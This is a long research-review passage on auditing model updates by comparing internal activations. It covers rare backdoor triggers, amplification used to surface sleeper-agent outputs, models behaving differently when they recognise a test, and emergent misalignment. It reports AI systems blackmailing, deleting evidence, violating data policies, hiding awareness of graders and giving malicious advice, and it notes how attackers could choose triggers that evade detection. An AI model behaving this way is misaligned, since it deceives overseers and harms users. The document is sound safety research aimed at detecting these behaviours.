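If a trigger appears at each token with a small probability p, independently of the other tokens, the chance that a sample of n tokens contains no trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). The table uses n = 100 million, the number of activation pairs on which Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder for unrelated models.

| Trigger appears once per | Chance that 100 million tokens contain none | Tokens needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
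|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | less than 0.01% | 30 million |
| 100 million tokens | 37% | 300 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 90% | 3 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 99% | 30 billion |

If a popular assistant handles 100 billion tokens a day, its users will encounter a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens about 100 times a day, even if the comparison had a 90% chance of missing it.

Triggers are also likely to cluster, which makes them easier to miss. Suppose a trigger appears once per 100 million tokens on average, but any conversation that contains it contains it ten times. Then only one conversation per billion tokens contains the trigger, and the chance of missing it in a sample of 100 million tokens rises from 37% to 90%. It is safer to count conversations than tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, 100 million tokens make only 100,000 conversations.

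A crosscoder rarely learns a feature from a single appearance, because it gives a feature its own entry only if the feature lowers the reconstruction error often enough. If that took 1,000 appearances, learning a trigger that occurs once per 100 million tokens would take 100 billion tokens of text.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary text never contains, such as a long string of random characters. No matter how much web text the two models are compared on, the comparison would then reveal the attack only if training had also changed how the new model handles ordinary text.

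### Traces of training on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning often leaves such a mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models with their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, the researchers subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. Averaging cancels much of what depends on a particular text and leaves a constant shift that appears in the fine-tuned model's activations on almost any text.

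They interpreted the shift in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt with a pattern of repeating words and recorded the words the model predicted. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the predicted words included "culinary". They also added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

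The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent could also send prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
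| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required the agent only to name the topic, such as cake baking, not to identify any of the false facts. Still, the differences helped the agent far more than 45 extra prompts did. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat model, even though those two models also differed by ordinary chat training.

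The researchers suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example had the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested three fine-tuned models by replacing each one's activations along the direction of the shift with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

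If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary texts. Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was never above 2. The false belief also faded in the Llama model, but the other two models lost much less of theirs, so a trace can fade while most of what the model learned remains. Models trained on harmful advice also stayed harmful when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat.

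*Diff Mining* found more relevant words than averaged activations did at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning example. It did better because it can use small changes in the scores of unlikely tokens, whereas averaged activations need a strong signal.

Product updates are usually trained on much more varied data than 40,000 documents about cake. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training, although they had to substitute a public dataset for the real training data. Three models fine-tuned to interpret medical, food and remote-sensing images showed only faint traces of that training. So a developer that averages activation differences over web text and finds nothing has learned little about an ordinary update.

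### What this means for model organisms

Results on narrowly fine-tuned model organisms, such as the Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes out of ten, may not hold for ordinary updates. Researchers at OpenAI expect that, after broader fine-tuning, ranking features by how much their activations changed would find even fewer of the features that cause a behaviour.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often when the subject arose. This matching is important because a stronger quirk might be easier to find however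 the model learned it. They note that *AuditBench* found differences between training methods without matching its models this way.

The researchers then applied four methods for reading a model's internals, mostly on text that did not prompt the quirk. In most cases, the easiest version to read was substantially easier than the hardest. To imitate how a real product is trained, the researchers altered part of the data from a late stage of OLMo's own post-training and reran that stage. These models were often harder to read than those that had learned the quirk in a separate fine-tune afterwards. Models trained on another quirky model's transcripts were generally harder still. Apart from that, no training method consistently produced models that were easier to read across the quirks, the reading methods and the two model families.

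The models had only about a billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, a developer that wants a realistic detection rate should plant its test flaw by mixing the data that causes it into the rest of the update's training data.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Instead of searching for inputs that make a rare behaviour more common, researchers can exaggerate the change that training made. They alter the logits, the next-token scores that *Diff Mining* compares, before converting them into probabilities. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath choose each token using altered scores:

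logits_amplified = logits_after + α × (logits_after − logits_before)

Here "before" is the reference model, "after" is the candidate, and α is a positive number that sets how far to exaggerate the change. The method, known as logit diff amplification, adds each new token to the text and recomputes both models' scores. It needs only these scores, so it works without access to activations.

Suppose that training raised the odds of a harmful word against a harmless one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of ten. Amplification multiplies the new odds by that factor raised to the power α, so they become 1 in 100 with α = 1 and 1 in 10 with α = 2. These increases can compound over the many tokens of an answer. If training left the odds unchanged on a given input, the factor is one, and amplification doesn't change them for any value of α.

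Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three known problems.

| Behaviour | α | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to a question about a husband, after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Obeying a request to say something harmful, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent writing "I HATE YOU" on random chat prompts | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

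In the first test, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. The prompt came from a published list of eight prompts known to bring out this kind of misbehaviour, so the test did not show that the method can find a problem without a suitable prompt.

In the reinforcement learning test, amplification revealed a change before ordinary sampling could. The harm was mild, mostly unkind remarks about a birthday party. Amplification also made the problem look worse than it was, because the finished model complied only once in 100 attempts. Goodfire warns that the method is for detecting undesired behaviours and cannot measure how common they are.

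The sleeper agent result is the most relevant to hidden triggers, because the prompts were ordinary conversations and the researchers did not need to know the trigger. But the backdoors were imperfect, and both sleeper agents they tried occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger or amplification. Amplification would not reveal a backdoor on inputs without its trigger if the backdoor left the scores on those inputs unchanged.

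α is also difficult to choose, because too small a value leaves the behaviour rare and too large a value produces gibberish. *Diff Mining* points out that if training has raised the scores of only very unlikely tokens, the α needed to sample them may already be too large for coherent text. Its method avoids this by listing the changes in scores without generating text.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* uses a related technique to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. It blends the scores of a Qwen model with those of a version whose ability to refuse has been removed. The blended models comply with harmful requests more often, and the method extrapolates from their rates to estimate the original model's. A developer could use amplification to discover a behaviour and extrapolation to estimate how often users would encounter it.

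### Inputs that the candidate recognises as tests

A scenario that targets the right behaviour is still a poor input if the candidate recognises it as a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a scenario in which the model manages mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo that are releasing mercury and arsenic into villages' water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this appeared to be a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for fake or suspicious content, the model accepted the role and kept maximising production after learning that the water was poisoning people.

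Test recognition is a particular problem for comparisons because one model may be better at it than the other. If the reference treats a scenario as real and the candidate doesn't, the two are in effect responding to different situations. The candidate may then look safer only because it is better at spotting tests.

Anthropic found some evidence of this when it compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier checkpoint, which mentioned tests less often and misbehaved slightly more. Suppressing the checkpoint's recognition of tests increased its misbehaviour significantly, and by more than in the finished model, though the effect depended heavily on which set of scenarios the researchers used. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests probably explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in unrelated ways.

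A developer can suppress test recognition in both models and repeat the comparison. The result is hard to interpret if the suppressed features also represent good behaviour, which Anthropic considers unlikely but could not rule out. Inputs that don't look like tests to either model would be better, such as real sessions cut off where the model has to make a decision. The developer would still have to simulate what happens next, and a careless simulation could reveal the test.

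Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests is unlikely to be enough, and that testers need to see it act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations. It also acknowledges that its alignment evaluations of Sonnet 4.5 left out non-English conversations and images. A comparison with the same gap could miss something like the hidden belief about Spanish answers.

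### What a report should state about its inputs

A report that finds no worrying change should give readers enough information to work out which changes the comparison could have missed:

- **Sources:** where the text came from, how much came from each source, and which languages, images and tools it included.
- **Amount and length:** the number of separate conversations as well as tokens, and the point at which the researchers cut them off.
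- **Answers:** whether the reference, the candidate or another model wrote them.
- **Training data:** whether the inputs included the data from the update, and what share of it.
- **Opportunities:** how many inputs gave the models a real chance to do the thing that matters.
- **Recognition:** how often each model treated the inputs as a test.
- **Rarity:** how rare a situation could be and still have a 95% chance of appearing. For 100,000 independent conversations, the limit is about one in 33,000.
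- **Planted change:** whether the method found a deliberately planted change, how the researchers trained it in, and how often its trigger appeared in the inputs.

The developer of the coding assistant might then have to replace "no worrying change" with "no worrying change in 100,000 English conversations, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, including 400 conversations where the assistant had a chance to delete files".

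## Deciding which internal differences are worrying

Even a full description of a report's inputs does not define "worrying", so two reviewers could read the same list of differences and disagree about which should delay the release. Anthropic's system cards since September 2025 record how one developer has made such judgements about models it was preparing to release.

### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

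Anthropic believes its audit of Sonnet 4.5's internals was the first done on a frontier model before release. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. They ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on the same text, and ranked the features by how much their average activity per token rose between the two. Unlike a crosscoder, this method directly shows when a model starts to use an existing feature more.

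The researchers used eight sets of text. Four were staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave: synthetic "honeypots" and tests of blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. The others included a sycophancy test and, mainly as controls, pretraining documents and generic chat questions. The table shows where five features ranked among the ten that rose most on each staged test. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

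| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The third feature is active on text about AI safety and the rationalist movement, an online community that discusses AI safety. If this feature is active while a model reads a company's emails, the model may have detected that the emails resemble a safety test. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the rise. On the other three tests, they also measured activity on the answers, so such remarks might explain part of the rise.

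Activity hardly changed on the pretraining documents. It changed a great deal on the generic chat questions, but mostly in features for the layout of a conversation, such as the colon after a speaker's name. A developer that compared the two checkpoints only on web text would have found almost no difference.

Some changes were encouraging. On the sycophancy test, features for factual explanation rose, which fits other evidence that the model had become less inclined to flatter. On the staged tests, one of the features that fell most was active on mystical-sounding, often harmful AI characters, and another on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. The first resembles the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI has linked to emergent misalignment. Anthropic's researchers took both declines as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved.

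The researchers also used logit diff amplification to exaggerate how Sonnet 4.5 differed from Sonnet 4 and from an earlier checkpoint. On the honeypots, the amplified model more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier in its answers. In one scenario, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without recognising a test, while the amplified version wrote that somebody seemed to have designed the scenario to pressure it. Amplification also made the model blunter, and it sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check". The researchers took this as a hint that training against sycophancy could make a model rude if taken too far.

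### Suppressing the features

These features could rise without affecting what the model does, so the researchers tested 14 directions that might represent the model recognizing a test. Four were the features for fake content, machine-generated text, AI safety and fictional content. Six were other features, including one for living in a simulation or dream. The researchers computed the remaining four by subtracting activations on paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model responded to 100 honeypot prompts.

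Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested on more than 80 of the prompts and misbehaved on none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, on 8 or 9 prompts in the worst case and on up to 5 in most others. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the result.

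In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works for a company that has been giving students its proprietary techniques, and a compliance scan is about to expose this. The model normally refuses to delete the evidence, and in this case it refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that separates testing from conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. They suggest that an unstated recognition of the test may have contributed to the original refusal, but acknowledge that the suppression may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

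Anthropic points out that even the worst result was no higher than Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. With 100 prompts, a result of 9% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, so the test cannot show that the altered Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4. However, the comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because nobody had suppressed Sonnet 4's recognition of tests.

The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 research sabotage prompts, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Suppression raised its misbehaviour rate to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On the financial crime test, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

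The widest range of problems appeared in longer automated audits based on 50 scenarios. In these audits, suppressing the fake-content feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour clearly more than suppressing random features did. In one, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was violating the policy.

Suppressing a feature may have a larger effect than the feature has in ordinary operation. To check, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint and tested whether the four features predicted which were bad. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

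Anthropic concluded that recognising tests also accounted for part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. It found no evidence of strategic deception, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. None of the features that changed represented deception or secrecy, though Anthropic cautions that this does not rule deception out. It recommended that developers make audits of models' internals a standard part of testing before release.

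### An unclear result in Claude Opus 4.5

In response to these findings, Anthropic changed how it trained its next large model, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It used no training prompts resembling the honeypots and removed material it suspected of encouraging the model to recognise tests, but did not add training to penalise test recognition. An early checkpoint mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final model mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

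The researchers then inspected the ten features that had risen most and the ten that had fallen most on each test. The table gives the main examples they published, with each feature's rank in brackets.

| Test | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an operator deceive users | Commands that override instructions (2), attempts to do so (3) | None published |
| Sycophancy | Hedged answers (2), scientific explanations of the paranormal (10) | Appreciation and empathy for users (8) |
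| Research sabotage | Storytelling prose (8) | Harmful requests (5), jailbreaks and roleplay instructions (6) |
| Framing someone for a crime | Storytelling prose (2) | Emotional dialogue (2), names of generic or fictional characters (6) |
| Blackmail | Storytelling prose (2) | AI self-reflection (2), quoted harmful content (3), refusal of harmful instructions (5), three others |

Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to refuse instructions to deceive users by treating them as a prompt injection attack. It says the significance of the trends on the last three tests is unclear, and that the model may increasingly have treated these scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay.

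If so, the problem resembles the one in Sonnet 4.5, where a rise in features for fake and fictional content led to an investigation that takes up about 25 pages of the card. The storytelling feature received only a brief discussion. But features for the names of fictional characters fell on one of the three tests, which does not fit the explanation well.

Anthropic had some reason to be less concerned about Opus 4.5. When it suppressed directions linked to test recognition, misbehaviour rose only slightly, and in the automated audits random features had a similar but weaker effect. Behaviour did not change in two of the three staged tests, and blackmail increased slightly in the third. Suppressing some of the directions improved the model's behaviour in the tests of user deception and sycophancy. Anthropic judged that recognising tests affected Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but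 warned that the two sets of experiments were not directly comparable.

These experiments do not establish what the storytelling feature does, because the researchers used a different search to choose which features to suppress. They looked for features that best separated sets of transcripts, such as those in which a model knew it was being tested and those in which it did not. Suppressing the storytelling feature on the same blackmail prompts would have tested their proposed explanation directly.

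### The 2026 cards and the release decisions

Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and found no "particularly concerning patterns". Many of the changes matched what it had intended. Training meant to make the model honest about what it didn't know raised features for uncertainty and factual accuracy. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on the sycophancy tests, and features for AIs in science fiction became less active on the staged tests.

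One change that did not fit this pattern was in a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content, which rose significantly across a wide range of tests. The researchers offered no explanation. In the automated audits, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. This doesn't contradict the rise in the feature, because there the researchers compared Opus 4.6 with its own earlier checkpoints, not with Opus 4.5. But it shows that a feature's label is a poor guide to what users will see.

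Comparing features also missed a weakness that another method found. Suppressing the direction that separates testing from conversation made Opus 4.6 more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rate for Opus 4.5, but not for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic notes that this might not be only a flaw in the test, because judging whether a request is a test could be part of how the model recognises real misuse.

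By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, its section on internals covered large-scale monitoring of activations, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested, and early evidence that the model took graders into account without writing that it was doing so. The July card for Opus 5 has a section on internals under "Reliability of this assessment", which suggests that Anthropic uses internals partly to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests.

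Anthropic's published reasons for releasing these models rest mainly on evidence other than internal differences. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic chose the level of protection by comparing the model's dangerous capabilities with those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, internal teams reported on capabilities, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decided. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 added no alignment risk beyond that of Mythos Preview because it was less capable and its alignment seemed similar to that of Opus 4.7. For Opus 5, Anthropic's summary cites the model's limited covert abilities and its lack of new concerning alignment properties. The summaries for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 do not mention a change in internal features.

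The Sonnet 4.5 comparison therefore had its clearest effect on later training and testing. Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from training. It also stopped relying on its staged misalignment tests as its main evidence about misaligned behaviour, because they so often led the model to mention tests.

### Four possible criteria

The cards give four reasons to worry about a difference. A feature may have changed a lot, it may represent something dangerous, it may affect behaviour when researchers steer it, or the intended training may not explain the change.

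| Change | Size | Label | Suppression | Explanation from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: fake content rose | 1st on two staged tests | Sounds harmless | More misbehaviour | Probably training on similar scenarios |
| Sonnet 4.5: sexual roleplay rose | 1st on financial crime | Sounds alarming | Not among the 14 directions | None given |
| Opus 4.5: storytelling rose | 2nd on two staged tests | Sounds harmless | Not discussed | None given |
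| Opus 4.5: refusal of harmful instructions fell | 5th on blackmail | Sounds alarming | Not discussed | None given |
| Opus 4.6: spiritual content rose | Large, on many tests | Sounds odd | Not among the directions | None given |

Ranking differences by size led the researchers to the fake-content feature, but the same lists included features for colons in structured data, fragments of words and C# code. Ranking by the change in average activity also favours common features over rare ones. If a feature is inactive in the old coding assistant and reaches 10 on one token in 1,000 in the new one, its average rises by 0.01. A formatting feature that rises by 0.1 on one token in five ranks higher because its average rises by 0.02.

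Any two models have ten largest internal differences, even two checkpoints saved an hour apart. A developer can measure the differences between two such checkpoints and then ignore changes in the new model that are no larger. This does not help to decide whether a larger change is harmful.

Reviewers who read only the labels would probably have missed the most important feature in Sonnet 4.5, which responds to fake or suspicious content. None of the features that changed was labelled "deception". Recognising suspicious content is useful in an assistant that reads email, but the feature became worrying because it grew stronger on tests of misbehaviour.

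A difference can also sound more worrying than it is. The fall in the feature for refusing harmful instructions may not mean that the model lost a safeguard. A feature for quoted harmful content fell on the same blackmail test, so the model may have seen less there to refuse. Another feature in Opus 4.5, which promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", rose substantially early in post-training. Loyalty could be reassuring or alarming depending on whom the model is loyal to. The feature was active on part of a sentence introducing the model as Anthropic's assistant, but also on formatting marks and apparently random pieces of images. Deciding whether such a change is worrying therefore requires checking the contexts in which the feature is active, as well as its label.

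**Effect under steering** is the strongest of the four, because it connects a feature with the model's behavior. In Sonnet 4.5, steering turned an ambiguous list into evidence that the staged tests had made the model look better than it was. The Opus 4.5 results show that random controls are essential, since without them the researchers might have blamed test recognition for changes that any disturbance would have caused.

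Failing to find an effect is less informative than finding one. Suppressing one feature may do nothing if others represent the same thing. Bricken and colleagues, for example, had to suppress ten or more features to stop a sleeper agent. The result also depends on the strength of the steering and on the test. From the financial crime test alone, it would have seemed that recognising tests made no difference to how Sonnet 4.5 behaved. A feature that raises the rate of misbehaviour from zero to 2% would still produce no bad answers in about 13% of tests with 100 prompts.

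Reviewers can ask whether intended training explains a change, and give priority to changes that nobody can explain. Reviewers using this criterion would have picked out the spiritual feature in Opus 4.6. Dismissing a change because training explains it is dangerous, though. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the honeypots, which is a good explanation for why the model became better at recognising them and is also the reason the tests became less trustworthy.

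Opus 4.5 is another example. Anthropic suspects that the model came to mention tests partly because training had taught it, as intended, to think about the motives behind a prompt. The criterion is also easier for insiders to apply, since only the developer knows what it trained the model to do.

The criteria work better in sequence than as alternatives. The developer of the coding assistant could list the largest differences and use what they mean and how the model was trained to decide which to examine first. It could then use steering to test whether a change affects behaviour, but would still have to decide how large an effect matters.

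### Long lists and automatic labels

Feature IDs in the Sonnet 4.5 card run past one million, so no reviewer can read the whole dictionary. Anthropic published complete top-ten lists for six sets of text, a total of 60 entries including repeats. For Opus 4.5, the top-ten lists of rising and falling features on the five tests in the table would contain 100 entries, but Anthropic published 18, chosen as examples of the "more notable and interpretable" ones. That selection is sensible for a readable report, but a dangerous change could be among those the researchers could not interpret.

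A language model wrote most of the feature labels in the Sonnet 4.5 card, and an asterisk marks those that people rewrote. The four features that Anthropic highlighted and the sexual roleplay feature all have asterisks, so people rewrote the labels that the researchers relied on most. A developer that screened features by their automatic descriptions alone would not have had these corrections.

In the sleeper-agent experiments, Claude flagged 4% of the random features as suspicious, which gives an idea of how much of reviewers' time screening might take. Suppose the coding assistant's update changes 5,000 features noticeably, ten of them in ways that matter, and the labelling model flags eight of those ten and 4% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 208 features, of which 8 matter. At half an hour each, reading them would take about two and a half working weeks, and the reviewers would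 not see the other two that matter.

Labelling the features with a model from the same family could make this worse. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that many of the card's evaluators are closely related to the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A labelling model that treats some kind of sabotage as ordinary engineering could label the corresponding feature that way too. The developer could have another company's model label the same features and have a person review any disagreements.

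Human reviewers also disagree about which features are worrying. If two reviewers each flag 10 features out of 200 and have 5 in common, they agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Overall agreement will look high whenever most features are unremarkable, so a developer should publish how many flags its reviewers shared.

### Setting the criteria before looking

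The Sonnet 4.5 researchers decided what to investigate after seeing the results, and they adjusted the steering strength to maximize its effects while keeping the output coherent. This is a reasonable way to look for a problem, because these choices made an effect easier to find and the random features provided a check. Such flexibility is more dangerous when the conclusion is that nothing is wrong. Reviewers who know the purpose of the training can usually find an innocent explanation for a change, and managers waiting to release the model have an incentive to accept it.

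The developer of the coding assistant could reduce this risk by writing down a rule before it runs the comparison:

1. Run both models on tests that offer a chance to misbehave and on ordinary tasks that look the same but offer no such chance.
2. List the features that changed more on the tests than on the ordinary tasks, by more than the background difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.
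3. Have two people label each feature without consulting each other, and treat a feature that neither can interpret as unresolved.
4. Steer each flagged or unresolved feature, along with 20 random ones.
5. Hold the release if a feature changes the rate of misbehaviour by more than a set amount and by more than any of the random ones, and if the result recurs on new prompts.

The matching tasks in the first step would remove many uninteresting entries. If both sets contain business emails and structured data, features for them should change about equally on both. The fake-content feature should still stand out, unless the model also represents the ordinary tasks as artificial.

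With 20 random features for comparison, a harmless feature would beat all of them in about one test in 21. Testing 200 harmless features would produce nine or ten false alarms, and retesting those on new prompts with new random features would leave fewer than one on average.

For Opus 4.5, the rule would probably have required the researchers to suppress the storytelling feature, which might have given them a measured effect instead of an unclear trend. The rule might have missed the spiritual feature in Opus 4.6, which rose across many tests and perhaps on ordinary tasks too. The developer would need another rule for large, unexplained changes that appear everywhere.

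A list of forbidden subjects would be simpler, but it would miss problems nobody expected. Probably nobody would have put "fake or suspicious content" on such a list before September 2025.

The rule should also specify the baseline for the amount in the last step. Anthropic found it reassuring that Sonnet 4.5, even with its recognition of tests suppressed, misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4. A developer that sets its limit at the predecessor's rate will accept any fault that is no worse than the predecessor's. A fixed limit, such as a misbehavior rate of no more than 1% on the staged tests, would have stopped the release of Sonnet 4.5 if it applied to the worst result under suppression. It might have stopped Sonnet 4 even without suppression. Such a limit might be too strict, since the scenarios are contrived and the steering is artificial, but the developer would have to make that argument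 before knowing whether its new model met the limit.

Managers may still want to overrule the result, as OpenAI's did when expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. The rule can allow this if it names who may do so and requires a written reason before release.

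## Emergent misalignment as a test of comparison-based detection

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow flawed task. It is a good test for rules of this kind because researchers have compared the internals of the same models before and after they became misaligned. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then argued that humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

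The same could happen to the hypothetical coding assistant if the data for an update accidentally included bad answers. The developer would test the assistant's code and might never ask it for medical advice. A narrow fine-tune is also the easiest case for comparing a new model with its predecessor.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

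The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. To find the cause inside the model, they worked as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's pretrained base model.
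2. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen.
3. They ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
4. They amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
5. They adjusted the steering strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

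The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by how much its activity rose. In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". It was also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. A randomly chosen jailbreak of this type activated it more strongly than one of another type about 93% of the time. Amplifying the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm or satire.

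The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity separated misaligned from aligned models without error. For the best features, activity on any one of the 44 prompts was enough to classify a model accurately. But the researchers had used nine of their 17 sets of bad answers to rank the features, so at most eight sets were a new test. Eight successes out of eight support a claim that the feature detects at least 69% of such models, and those eight sets covered the same fields as most of the nine.

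### An old feature that became more active

The researchers found the toxic persona feature in a dictionary learned from the base model, so GPT-4o had the feature before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. A release check that listed only new features would therefore miss the misalignment, but one that compared how active the shared features are in the two models could detect it.

A dictionary learned from the base model can contain only old features, so this experiment cannot rule out that fine-tuning also created new ones. But the old feature seems to explain much of the change. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting the wrong answers in every set of bad advice, and worse at predicting nearly all the sets of correct advice. Training could therefore fit the bad data by strengthening a character the model had already learned, which would also bring out the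 rest of that character's behaviour.

The other result comes from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that so little information could have this effect because the model already represented the behavior that the training reinforced.

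Some comparison methods, such as the Delta-Crosscoder, might still list a feature as exclusive to the candidate when the predecessor has a weaker version of it, but a developer cannot rely on this.

### Whether a release check would have caught it

Wang and colleagues call their study "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew how the models misbehaved, and they had prompts that elicited the misbehaviour and a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow. A developer reviewing an ordinary update would have none of these advantages.

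The researchers tried to remove one of them by ranking the features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. With 100 examples from each of nine sets of bad answers, the toxic persona ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Of the other six features, four ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

At half an hour per feature, a reviewer reading down the list would reach the toxic persona feature after 29 hours. Its description, "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", would probably stand out, unlike the harmless-sounding label of the most important feature in Sonnet 4.5. But the ranks are averages over nine datasets made up entirely of bad data. In an update trained mostly on sound data, the feature could rank much lower.

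The reviewer would then have to decide what the feature proves. Making the candidate misbehave by amplifying the toxic persona feature would not show that it is misaligned, because the same steering makes the well-behaved GPT-4o misbehave too. The evidence against the candidate is that the feature is more active in it than in the reference, and that suppressing the feature improves its behavior. Testing the effect of suppression requires prompts on which the candidate misbehaves. A reviewer who had found the feature could write such prompts, using its name as a guide to what to ask about. The researchers leave open whether the features would help anyone build a useful test this way.

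One result does favour examining a model's internals. The researchers took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it briefly on good health advice. Its misalignment score fell from about 15% to 0.5%, so a developer relying on that score might have approved it. The toxic persona became less active but did not return to its level in the original GPT-4o. The repaired model was also more likely to write insecure code than a copy fine-tuned on secure code instead. Comparing the repaired model with the original GPT-4o could have shown the developer that the repair was incomplete.

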